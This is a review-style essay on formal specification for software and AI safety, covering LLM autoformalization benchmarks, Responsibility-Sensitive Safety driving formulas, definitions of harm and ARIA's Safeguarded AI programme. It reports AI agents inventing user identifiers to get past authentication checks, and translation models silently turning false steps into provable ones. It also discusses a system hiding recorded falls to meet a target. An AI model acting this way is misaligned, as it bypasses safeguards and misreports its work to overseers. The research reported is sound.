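An engineer whose requirement contains a false claim would want the translation to keep it, so that the proof fails and reveals the error. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested whether translations keep such errors. They used a language model to slightly alter 12,784 steps from correct mathematical arguments, making each one false. Eight systems then translated the original and altered steps into Lean. A faithful translation of a false step is also false, so if a prover could prove the translation, the system had silently corrected the error.

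One step assumed that 3ˣ = 5, which holds when x is about 1.46. It follows that 3ˣ⁺² is 45, but the altered version had 51 instead. Kimina, a small model trained for translation into Lean, correctly made x a real number in the original but made it a natural number in the altered version. Since 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9, no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an assumption that can never hold, so the specification was vacuous and the wrong answer had a valid proof.

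All four of the specialised models in the study often corrected errors silently. Goedel, the best of them at translating correct steps, did so most on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues suggest that this happens because developers train these models to produce statements that a prover can prove. The general-purpose models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus, made silent corrections much less often. On this evidence, a general-purpose model is a better choice than a specialised one for drafting specifications.

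### Testing the specification without a proof

Many of these results depend on how hard the proofs are as well as on how good the specifications are. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked six models from 2025 and earlier to specify 164 small Python tasks in Rocq. They tested each specification by having a model prove that it accepted known correct outputs. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 46 tasks, or 28%. Expert-written specifications for the same tasks passed on only 50, because the proving model couldn't find the proofs. Gemini's low score therefore reflects the prover's limits more than the quality of its specifications.

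In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by making the specifications executable. They gave agents 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, and asked only for a precondition and a postcondition for each. Then they ran each specification on cases with known answers. Some cases came from "hacks", inputs that contestants devised to break each other's programs.

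A simple search task illustrates the possible mistakes. Given an array in increasing order, the program must return the first position of a number k, counting from 0, or −1 if k is absent.

| Faulty draft | Case that exposes it |
|---|---|
| The precondition requires every element to be larger than the one before | It rejects the valid array 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 |
| The precondition checks only the array's length | It accepts 3, 2, 3, which is out of order |
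| The postcondition does not allow −1 | It rejects the right answer when k is 24 |
| The postcondition accepts any position that holds k | It accepts position 3 for 20, which first occurs at position 1 |

Because of the first mistake, a search program verified against that draft could do anything with an array that contains a repeated value. The mistake is easy to underestimate because a stricter condition sounds safer.

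Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three models with downloadable weights (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6) did so on between 21% and 26%. Each agent could spend at most $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem. These results are much better than those for faulty C programs, but the comparison is loose because the agents here could run their drafts on sample cases and had no faulty code that might mislead them.

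GPT-5.3-Codex could often solve a problem even when its specification of that problem was faulty. It solved 153 of 187 such problems when asked for an ordinary Python program. It was less good at spotting its own mistakes. When asked to judge 191 of its faulty specifications, it approved 49, or about a quarter.

In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined whether specifications that Verus accepts have the right meaning. They used older models: GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder and two from DeepSeek. Of 7,081 specifications that Verus had accepted along with the code, 42.3% passed three further checks of their meaning. One that failed was for a function that returns a shortest list from a collection. It required the result to be as short as the shortest list, but not to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], it would accept [9].

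The other 57.7% were not all wrong. Many failed only because Verus could not prove them equivalent to a reference specification, which may reflect the limits of the proof search. About 24% of the accepted specifications had firm evidence of a fault, such as a wrong verdict on a test case. Acceptance was also a bad way to rank models. On tasks where both had scores, Verus accepted DeepSeek-Reasoner's specifications 24 percentage points more often than Llama's, but there was no clear difference in how well the two models' specifications matched the references.

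### Results with newer models

Most of these studies used models that were no longer the best available when the results came out. Zhang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence about newer models. They also gave their textbook statements to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which produced translations that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements in one attempt without tools. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83.3% for each model, compared with 20.7% for its own single attempts.

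Even those figures probably understate the newer models' accuracy. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the 54 translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected, and attributed only 4 of the rejections to translation errors. They attributed most of the rest to mistakes in GPT-5.2's judgement, and some to textbook statements that were false or ambiguous. Opus was reviewing some of its own work, and in an earlier trial this kind of review had missed about one error in six. But part of the finding doesn't depend on any reviewer, because Lean proved that the two versions were equivalent in nine pairs of translations that GPT-5.2 had graded differently.

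Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so the newer models' full error rate is unknown. The textbooks are also public, so both models may have seen them in training. Still, quoting the GPT-5.2 agent's 57.7% as the current state of the art would be wrong.

Better drafts make rejections harder to interpret. Let e be the share of unfaithful drafts, f the share of faithful drafts that a judge wrongly rejects, and m the share of unfaithful ones that it wrongly accepts. The share of rejections that are real errors is

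e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

If f and m are both 10% and 30% of the drafts are bad, 79% of rejections are correct. If only 1% of the drafts are bad, 8% of rejections are correct. Eleven of every twelve rejections would then be false alarms, and the person reviewing them may well stop reading them carefully.

### Using models to criticise and compare drafts

Models seem to be better at judging whether code matches a requirement than at stating the requirement formally. Wang and colleagues tested 557 of their programs with HoarePrompt, a method in which a model works through the code, describes in English what is true at each point, and then decides whether the program meets the requirement. GPT-5.5 accepted 87.5% of the correct programs and 6.4% of the faulty ones this way. With formal specifications, it had accepted 25.2% of the correct programs and 3.7% of the faulty ones in the full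 set. HoarePrompt doesn't prove that a program is correct, but an engineer could use its judgments to decide which drafts and programs to examine first.

Models can also catch errors that people miss. Zhang and colleagues tested their two-model review on translations that people had already labelled, and it flagged four that most of the human reviewers had passed. Lean confirmed that two of the four were wrong. One of those two had dropped the condition a ≤ b, which made the statement false. *Sage* (2026) moves this kind of criticism into the repair loop, so that a model checks each draft's meaning as well as whether it compiles.

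Comparing drafts may be the most promising use, because a proof assistant can help compare them. Zhang and colleagues took 183 pairs of accepted translations of the same statement and used automatic tools to prove 113 of the pairs equivalent, including 67 that were written differently. When two drafts are not equivalent, an engineer who can't read the formulas can still answer a plain question about a case where the drafts give different results, such as whether position 3 is an acceptable answer in the search above.

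Comparing two drafts cannot expose a mistake that both share. This was also true of the two teams that described seL4, but models may share more mistakes than two groups of people would. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 98.7% of the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so it added very little as a second judge.

Comparison can also uncover faults in specifications that people already trust. *VerusEval* screened its 762 reference specifications and flagged 61 for review, and reviewers judged 36 of those probably defective. After they restored a missing guarantee in one, 10 of the 11 drafts that had failed against it were equivalent to the corrected version. Trying to formalise code is useful even when the specification is never finished. The CPython project, for example, produced hundreds of bug reports.

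### Requirements that leave something out

Contest problems and textbook theorems are unusually complete. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that industrial requirements tend to be vaguer, and a vague requirement may have no single faithful translation. For instance, writers follow two conventions on whether an equilateral triangle counts as isosceles. If the writer doesn't state the convention, a good judge should report that it cannot decide.

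*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) tested four recent models on this. With the full context, GPT-6 Astra judged 96.9% of the items correctly, and GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 scored within about three points of it. When missing context made an item undecidable, Astra identified it as undecidable 28.2% of the time, and Opus 5 only 2.4%. In the remaining cases the models mostly gave a verdict anyway, which means they had filled the gap with an assumption the requirement did not contain.

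## Specifying harm and other effects on the outside world

The requirement "keep a safe distance from the car in front" leaves far more unspecified than a programming-contest problem does. No existing program defines the right distance, since two safely driven cars may keep quite different distances. The requirement also concerns what happens on the road, so a verifier can check it only relative to a world model, as *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) explains.

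### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a hand-written set of driving rules. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a driving-systems company, introduced it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). For one car following another in the same lane, RSS assumes that the front car may suddenly brake as hard as it can. The rear car takes some time to respond, may accelerate throughout that time, and then brakes more gently until it stops. A distance is safe if the cars would not collide even under these conditions. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that the response time is necessary because no car could follow a rule that required an instant reaction.

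The smallest safe distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

or zero if that comes out negative. Here v is the rear car's speed, w is the front car's speed and ρ is the response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a during the response and then brakes by at least b, while the front car brakes by at most B.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 1 second, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 m/s². During the response the rear car covers 21 m and speeds up to 22 m/s. It then needs 22²/8 = 60.5 m to stop, while the front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 m. The safe distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m.

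| Assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| The values above | 56.5 m |
| The rear car brakes at 6 instead of 4 | 36.3 m |
| The response takes half a second | 40.4 m |
| Worn tyres limit the rear car to 3 | 76.7 m |
| A wet road limits both cars to 3 | 35.0 m |
| The front car hits a stationary lorry and stops dead | 81.5 m |

At 56.5 m, the rear car would be safe on the wet road but could crash in the fourth and sixth cases. A proof that the car always keeps the required distance would still be correct, because worn tyres and stationary lorries are outside its assumptions.

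The formula also compares only the places where the two cars stop. The 2017 paper justifies this by arguing that once the cars have equal speeds, the front car is slower from then on, so the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end. That holds only if the front car brakes at least as hard as the rear one. Suppose an engineer knows that the lorry ahead can't brake harder than 4 m/s² and that their own car will brake at 8 m/s². The formula then gives a safe distance of 1.25 m. In the first second, however, the lorry slows while the car accelerates, and the gap shrinks by 3 m, so they collide.

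*Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) prints the formula correctly but describes *a* as the front car's maximum acceleration instead of the rear car's. If the rear car can accelerate at 5 m/s² and the front car at 1 m/s², this mistake makes the formula give 50.6 m instead of 75.6 m.

According to *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a car that is far enough behind the vehicle ahead may accelerate or brake freely. Once it is too close, it must begin what RSS calls the proper response, in this case braking, within the response time. The aim is that the car should never cause an accident, though it may still be in one. If another driver hits it from behind at a red light, it has satisfied RSS, although its passengers may be badly hurt. This makes the rule practical, since no car can prevent every collision. But it also means that the specification is partly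 about blame, so a proof that the car satisfies it does not guarantee that nobody will be injured.

### Who sets the numbers

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* defines b as the hardest braking that is still comfortable. Physics limits b but does not determine it, because people differ about what is comfortable. Raising b from 4 to 6 shortens the gap by 20 m, which fits more cars on the road and leaves less room for others to cut in, but it also makes stops rougher and gives the driver behind less time to react. Companies that sell cars and everyone else on the road therefore have a stake in the choice of b.

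Assumptions about other people are harder still. *Overview of P2846* (2022), from IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards, raises the question of whether developers should assume that somebody could jump sideways into the road at any moment, or consider only what is reasonably foreseeable from experience. A car with a response time of 1 second and braking of 4 m/s² can stop within 5 m only if it is going no faster than about 12.5 km/h. Under the first assumption, it would have to slow to that speed for every pedestrian standing at the kerb 5 m ahead.

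IEEE chose the second option. Its standard 2846, published in April 2022, lists a minimum set of assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in their safety models, and ways to check that they have done so. A recommended practice from IEEE (2024) describes how to find values for those assumptions in a given scenario, update them as the scenario unfolds, and validate them by analysing the model's behaviour.

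This is useful because a regulator can now ask two companies for the same list and compare their answers. But "reasonably foreseeable" has no numerical threshold, so someone has to decide what it covers. Deciding that a child running out from behind a van is not foreseeable means accepting some risk to children, though the decision may look like a technical parameter. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) raises the same problem for AI generally, putting "Define the harms and acceptable risks" first in its list of gaps in regulation.

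### Defining harm

RSS avoids the word "harm" by specifying distances. A more general specification would need a definition, and in 2022 Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed one based on causation. In outline, an action x harms a person if:

1. the outcome is worse for that person than some default level, and
2. there is an alternative action x′ such that doing x instead of x′ caused this outcome instead of a better one.

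Suppose an AI system prescribes a painkiller that raises a patient's health from 0.6 to 0.8, on a scale where 1 is full health, when another drug would have raised it to 0.95. The system has harmed the patient if the default is full health, but has only helped less than it could have if the default is the patient's condition on arrival. Condition 2 depends just as heavily on which alternatives the model includes. Suppose a self-driving car swerves into a barrier and breaks its passenger's arm. The swerve did no harm if the only alternative in the model is driving straight into a lorry and killing the passenger, but it did harm the passenger if the model also includes braking two seconds earlier.

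The definition supplies the logic, but people still have to choose the scale, the default and the alternatives, much as they have to choose a braking rate in RSS. This is progress, because a hospital and its patients can argue more productively about a default level than about the meaning of "harm".

Limiting the probability of harm involves another choice. The simplest limit, as before, is on the difference between the probability of harm if the system acts and if it does nothing. Dalrymple's original thesis for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme proposed something stricter, a limit on the probability that the system harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing:

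P(harmed if the system acts, and unharmed if it does nothing) ≤ ε

Suppose 1% of patients would be injured if the system treated them, and 1% would be injured if it didn't. The difference between the two probabilities is zero. The stricter probability is also zero if the same patients would be injured either way, but it is 1% if treatment spares all the patients who would have been injured without it and injures an equal number of others. Hospital statistics would be identical in both cases, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. The world model has to specify which case is real, and a clinical trial that compares groups can't determine this.

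Even a good definition of harm will have disputed cases. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them. Requiring a system to satisfy every plausible definition is cautious, but sometimes no action satisfies them all. If one definition counts untreated pain as harm and another counts the side effects of treatment, the painkiller system may have no permitted choice for some patients. A specification could instead require that a chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but a verifier would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

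Engineers can also replace harm with something they can measure, such as the number of falls a hospital records. But according to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good one once people or machines aim at it. A system that is supposed to reduce recorded falls could discourage nurses from recording them. Dalrymple and colleagues answer part of this objection by requiring that a safety specification be something a system can satisfy completely. A system required to keep recorded falls to at most five a month has no reason to aim for four, whereas a system rewarded for every fall avoided always has a reason to lower the count. But if falls are harder to prevent than to hide, even the system with the limit has a reason to hide them until the count reaches five. The limit therefore reduces the problem by an amount that depends on how good the measure is.

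### Specifying something easier

One way around these difficulties is to use a conservative predicate, a condition that is sufficient but not necessary for safety. An extreme version requires that an AI system have no incentive to influence the outside world, or even to learn about it. That might suit a program that only proves theorems, but it would rule out a power grid controller, whose purpose is to influence the grid. The RSS distance is a milder example, since cars can usually follow more closely without harm. Caution makes a system less useful, and a car that never leaves its garage would satisfy RSS. Researchers have also proposed weaker conditions, such as not resisting a shutdown, that make a system safer without guaranteeing safety.

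Specifying the whole system seems more promising for machines that move. A world model can contain pedestrians as objects with positions, and engineers can require the car as a whole to stay clear of them. The neural network is then one part of the car, so its failure to recognise someone leads to a violation, whereas in a level 4 specification the same failure changes who counts as a pedestrian.

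The verifier then needs a limit on how often the network fails. Redundant sensors can help. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss one pedestrian in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. But heavy fog can make both fail together, and the true rate could then be close to one in a thousand.

### Rules in order of priority

Requirements also conflict, as in Goldhaber's example of the person standing in the lane beside a double yellow line. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying self-driving cars with a rulebook, an idea from Andrea Censi and colleagues in 2019. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority, in which each rule scores how badly a manoeuvre violates it. A short one might be:

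1. Do not hit people.
2. Do not cross a double yellow line.
3. Do not brake sharply.

Staying in the lane and hitting the person violates rule 1, while swerving violates only rule 2, so the car swerves. The rule about yellow lines needs no exception for this case, and each rule stays short enough for a person to check. People who can't agree whether noise matters more than delay can also leave those two rules unranked.

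If the rules are strictly ranked and rule 1 measures the chance of hitting someone, then reducing that chance from one in a billion to slightly less justifies any amount of sharp braking. To avoid this, designers would need a threshold below which rule 1 counts as satisfied, which is another level of acceptable risk that someone would have to choose. A car that follows its rulebook picks the best manoeuvre available, which may still hit someone, so a proof that the car follows the rulebook does not show that it never hits anyone.

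### Learning the specification from people

A machine may be able to infer what people want from what they do, even if they can't write it down. Reward learning uses data to estimate a reward function, which gives each outcome a score. It assumes that such a function can represent a person's preferences. A verifier could then try to prove that an AI system respects the preferences the function describes.

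Many reward functions fit the same data, however much of it there is. Suppose a passenger always chooses a 20-minute route over a 15-minute one that adds a one-in-a-million risk of a crash. The choice shows that avoiding the risk is worth at least five minutes to this passenger, and a billion repetitions would show nothing more. A system that could save 30 minutes for the same risk would have to guess whether the passenger would want that. A reward function that scores every outcome zero also fits the data, because it makes every choice equally good.

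The estimate also depends on assumptions about how people choose. A driver who follows 10 m behind a lorry may not mind the danger, or may have misjudged the distance. A learner that assumes people always act in their own interest will conclude that the driver likes tailgating. Different kinds of data narrow the range of possible functions, so asking the passenger directly about the 30-minute saving would help. But the learned function is usually a neural network, so people can't find its errors by reading it, as they can with a formula.

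Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which keeps uncertainty about the reward function instead of settling on one. It treats a person and an AI system as players in a game who share a reward that only the person knows. The system does best by learning what the person wants, often by asking.

For example, a household robot finds a pile of papers. Throwing them away is worth 5 if they are rubbish and −100 if they are not, and interrupting the owner to ask is worth −1. If the robot assigns a 10% probability to the papers mattering, throwing them away is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5 on average. Asking is worth 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5, so it asks. If it assigns only a 0.5% probability, throwing them away is worth about 4.5 and asking about 4.0, so it throws them away without asking. Whether the robot is cautious when it should be therefore depends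 on whether its probabilities are sensible.

A verifier could try to prove that such a robot benefits its owner. The proof would need a model of how the owner's words and actions reflect what they want, and the hard part would be specifying this model rather than the preferences themselves. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that most of the problems of reward learning carry over to this approach.

### Devices with narrow guarantees

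Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed in 2023 to start from hardware, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of their chips. Their design is a hierarchy of provably compliant systems. Simple devices, such as sensors, memory and processors, would form the bottom level. Proofs based on physics would show that each device meets its specification and reveals any failure or tampering. Engineers would build larger systems from these devices, and the proof for each system would rely on the proofs for its parts.

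Specifications at the lowest level can be short. Dalrymple and colleagues give the examples of a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, a sensor that erases its secret keys if someone tampers with it, AI chips that work only in a certain place or for a limited time, and a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens.

The synthesiser example shows how quickly a narrow property can turn into a broad one. "Never produce a sequence on this list" is almost as easy to formalise as sorting, but a list of exact sequences leaves out close relatives that may be just as dangerous. In their own fuller example, Dalrymple and colleagues ask for the rejection of any sequence that someone could use to make a pathogen or a toxin, which requires a world model that describes how molecular structure relates to disease. The list is still worth having because it would stop some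 attempts now and biologists can extend it, but it shouldn't be described as providing the broader guarantee.

### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Except for the simplest devices, all these routes depend on a world model, and critics doubt that adequate ones are possible. In a 2024 critique, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world itself. He also argued that for many of the most serious threats, nobody has models or measurements detailed enough to support a strong guarantee. One example is predicting how a new molecule would affect a human body.

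Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model should include its own uncertainty. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, and the system provably meets its specification within the model for n steps, then it meets the specification in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an error chance of one in a million per step, the lower bound on the probability of safety falls to about 90% over 100,000 steps. A self-driving car that makes ten decisions a second reaches that many steps in less than three hours. Raising the bound to 99.9% for the same trip would require an error chance of about one in a hundred million per step. The real probability of safety may be higher than the bound, since many modelling errors do no damage, but the proof alone does not support a higher figure.

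Somebody also has to justify ε. Records of past driving can support a value for conditions like those recorded. But Dalrymple and colleagues themselves warn that powerful AI systems are likely to create situations that nobody has seen before, for which there are no records.

People are especially hard to predict, so a world model can allow a range of behaviour, all of which the verifier must check. RSS, for example, allows the front car to brake at any rate up to 8 m/s². Widening the range makes the guarantee safer but the machine less useful, as the example of the pedestrian at the kerb shows.

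A bolder reply is that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. I don't see how to defend this inference in full, because a system needs to predict only one chain of failures to cause a blackout, while a verifier has to cover every chain.

Their most general reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is right, and it is a good reason to prefer a proof with stated assumptions to a vague assurance. But a stated assumption can still be false, and a road test, unlike a proof, can expose a problem that nobody thought to model, such as a worn tyre.

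### What people specify for AI agents now

Current practice with language-model agents, which act by calling tools such as databases and payment systems, is much more modest. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safety for such agents, only 8 of which were mainly about specification. The review defines a safety property as a formula about the agent's actions and the states in which it takes them, written in temporal logic, a notation for the order of events. A typical rule is that the agent must authenticate a user before opening that user's data. Rules like this concern events inside a computer, so they need little or no model of the outside world.

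Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark, GPT-4o translated English descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. 96.1% of its translations were valid, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models have done far better at translating textbook mathematics, so these figures probably understate what current models can do.

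The results on enforcement may go out of date more slowly. In one study of agents that handle customer transactions, 94% of unsafe actions were blocked, but in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks were completed both safely and correctly. Some agents invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks. A rule that requires an authentication step but not a genuine identity is a weak specification, and these agents found the gap without being asked to look for it. Another system, Agent-C, did better by steering the model to a permitted action instead of only blocking the forbidden one. GPT-5's compliance with the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task success rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of most such findings as very low because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

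### How ARIA planned to get its specifications

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme set out in 2024 to challenge the claim that nobody can formally specify real-world safety. Dalrymple's original thesis described a tool that would let experts on power grids or epidemics write world models and specifications without being mathematicians. AI assistants would help draft these, and teams of people would audit the results, since every later proof would depend on them.

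Two to four teams of social scientists would develop ways for the people affected to deliberate over acceptable risks, bargain where their aims conflicted, and decide whether a system should go into use. According to the thesis, this work mattered because a method for making AI systems obey any specification would also work for specifications that the affected people had no part in.

The plan also limited early applications to areas that scientists already understood well and where small changes in starting conditions would not make outcomes unpredictable, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing a supply chain. This partly answers Dickson's objection, because it leaves out the cases where the objection is strongest.

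The programme has since given up much of its work on physical systems. When it turned to cybersecurity, where it saw the most urgent need for guaranteed tools, ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that combine software with physical systems. Dalrymple became a technical adviser and Ammann took over as director.

In late 2026, ARIA was accepting proposals for security-critical software whose main security properties have machine-checked proofs. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks what they build. Each proof must include a threat model, a statement of what an attacker can and cannot do. The threat model replaces a model of roads or patients and is much easier to write. ARIA's *Funded projects* still lists active theoretical work on specification languages and on certifying AI agents in the world. Ammann expects the programme to finish at the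 end of 2027.

The first-round projects on physical applications are continuing to their scheduled end. In one of them, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, then built a library of mathematical models of their work. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test AI tools for getting medicines delivered on time.

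## Checking that a specification says what was meant

Once somebody has written a specification, whether for a kernel or for delivering medicines, somebody has to judge whether it says what people meant. A proof can't settle this, as critics of verification have pointed out for nearly fifty years. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that because what people want from a program is informal and the program itself is formal, the step from one to the other must be informal. Writing a formal specification only moves that step earlier.

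Most of De Millo and colleagues' paper was about proofs. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other mathematicians read its proof, attack it and reuse it, and De Millo and colleagues thought nobody would do this for thousands of tedious lines about a program. They also predicted that no verifier would ever pass a real-life program. That prediction was wrong, since seL4 and CompCert have both been verified, and proof checkers have removed the need for people to read the proofs. Leslie Lamport replied in a *Letter to the Editor* that year. He later said the paper made excellent observations, but objected that it compared sensible engineering with only the most naive view of verification.

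Their remarks on specifications have held up better. They argued that checking a program against a specification is worthwhile only if people derived the two independently. They also warned that specifications of real systems are long and peculiar, citing the French national railway's payroll, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates. Lipton repeated this point in *Discussion About Proving Again* (2022), which calls the correctness of real systems "very complex, very case based".

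### The objection now

*The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) attributes the recent excitement about verification mainly to AI coding. People don't fully understand the programs that AI agents write, so they want other reasons to trust the code, and the agents also make verification easier.

Keles (2026) updates the old objection in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. He argues that proofs need no outside review, but the definitions and models behind them do. When a proof took years, people assumed that researchers wouldn't risk their reputations on a trivial theorem, and other experts reviewed the work and built on it. Specifications therefore did go through a social process much like the one De Millo and colleagues described in mathematics. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, far more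 than those experts can review. He wants people to name the properties they have verified instead of calling software verified.

Fedorin (2026) adds in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* that whether a specification suits its purpose usually depends on the world outside the program, so better programming languages can do little to ensure that it does.

Nobody can prove that a specification is right, for the reasons above, but a single case can be enough to show that it contains an error. People can often judge a case even when they can't write down the general rule. Someone who could never fully define what they want from a bank account still knows that withdrawing £30 shouldn't reduce the balance by £60. Reviewers can therefore look for errors systematically by turning the formula into cases and short statements that people can judge.

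### Reading the formula

Suppose a bank wants a function that withdraws money. It receives the account's balance, old, and the amount requested. It pays out cash and leaves the balance at new. An engineer drafts a specification with no precondition and this postcondition:

new ≤ old

Every correct withdrawal satisfies the postcondition, but a program that pays out nothing and leaves the balance unchanged also satisfies it, as does one that deducts the amount twice. If old is 100 and amount is 30, new should be 70, but the postcondition also accepts 100 or 40 as the value of new.

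An expert who compares the formula with the bank's request, clause by clause, should reject this draft quickly, because neither "amount" nor "cash" appears in it. Longer formulas are harder to check. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 programmers short Python functions, each with a description and a postcondition written by a language model. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the rate expected from guessing. They were equally confident about both, and more experienced programmers did no better.

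One function returns a sorted list of the distinct elements that two lists share. An incorrect postcondition for it required the result to keep duplicates from the first list, so for the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it rejected the right answer, [1]. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this postcondition noticed that it was wrong.

For the same function, 92% of the programmers accepted the correct postcondition. But "correct" in this study meant only that a postcondition never rejects a right answer. This one requires every returned element to be in both lists, in order and without repeats, so a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. The programmers also rated how complete each postcondition was, and for the correct ones their ratings correlated at only 0.18 with the share of planted bugs that the postcondition could detect. Kaufman and colleagues take this as a sign that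 people can tell stronger specifications from weaker ones, but such a low correlation is rather weak evidence for that.

If one draft in ten were faulty and reviewers performed like these programmers, about 7% of the drafts they approved would be faulty, and they would reject a quarter of the good drafts. Specialists in verification may well do better. The postconditions came from old models. That matters less here because the study measured people, but newer models may make subtler mistakes.

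Explanations in plain English didn't help. When an explanation left out part of the postcondition, the programmers were less accurate than with an exact explanation, and more confident than with none. That is discouraging for any plan to have the public deliberate over a paraphrase of a safety specification.

Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten other programmers to think aloud. When these programmers judged a postcondition to be wrong, they had usually worked through a particular case that it got wrong. When they relied on intuition, they were mistaken 7 times out of 12.

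### Trying it on examples

As in the array-search task, a reviewer can try valid and invalid inputs on the precondition, and right and wrong outputs on the postcondition.

People naturally think of right outputs first, and the withdrawal draft passes all of those. Only a wrong output, such as a new balance of 100 or 40 after a withdrawal of 30, exposes the weakness. Having seen these, the engineer changes the postcondition to

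new = old − amount and cash = amount

Property-based testing can generate thousands of examples. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, a post on the research blog Proofs and Intuitions, reports that the technique helped find missing requirements in 10% of the specifications in leading benchmarks for verified code generation. These benchmarks measure how well models write verified programs, so a model could score points for a program that meets an incomplete specification but that its users would reject.

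Examples miss whatever nobody thinks to try. A generator that picks amounts between 1 and 100 would find nothing wrong with the new postcondition.

### Proving consequences

A reviewer can also state something simple that ought to follow from the specification, and ask a verifier to prove it. The integrity theorem for seL4 is a large example. For the bank, one such statement is that a withdrawal never raises the balance:

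new ≤ old

This original draft is a poor specification, but it works well as a test of a better one. The proof fails because new is 130 when amount is −30. A cash machine can't pay out −£30, so the customer would gain £30. The engineer adds the precondition amount > 0, and the proof succeeds.

Another good consequence is that money never appears or disappears:

new + cash = old

The original draft doesn't imply this, since it allows a new balance of 40 with only 30 paid out, so the reviewer would have found the double deduction. They would not have found the program that does nothing, because doing nothing also conserves money. Checking a consequence catches only the kind of mistake that the consequence rules out, and somebody has to think of the consequence first.

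### Testing for vacuity

The bank also expects that a balance never falls below zero. This proof fails when someone with £100 asks for £150. The engineer decides to treat affordable and unaffordable withdrawals separately, but by mistake lists both conditions as preconditions:

amount ≤ old and amount > old

No input satisfies both conditions, so every program now meets the specification vacuously. The bank's consequences also become easy to prove, so a reviewer who looked only at those proofs would think the specification had improved.

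The reviewer tests for this with a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula. The solver looks for an input that the precondition allows, and here it finds none. The corresponding mistake in a postcondition is a formula that is always true, which lets a program return anything. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) mentions a verified financial contract in which a partly vacuous specification had hidden a way to spend the same money twice.

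A vacuity test wouldn't have exposed the flaw in the original withdrawal draft, because that draft rejects some outputs, such as a balance of 130. The test also misses specifications that are nearly vacuous. If the precondition were amount = old, the test would find an input that satisfies it and pass, although the specification would cover only customers who empty their accounts.

### Comparing two versions

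The engineer deletes the mistaken condition, leaving a precondition that amount is above 0 and no more than old. Meanwhile a colleague who hasn't seen the draft writes another specification from the bank's request:

precondition: amount > 0

postcondition: if amount ≤ old, then new = old − amount and cash = amount; otherwise new = old and cash = 0

A solver can search for a case that one version allows and the other forbids. It might return old = 100, amount = 150 and new = −50. The engineer's version places no requirement on this case, because the input violates its precondition, but the colleague's version requires the function to refuse. Someone at the bank can then decide which version is right without reading either formula, or reject both if the bank offers overdrafts.

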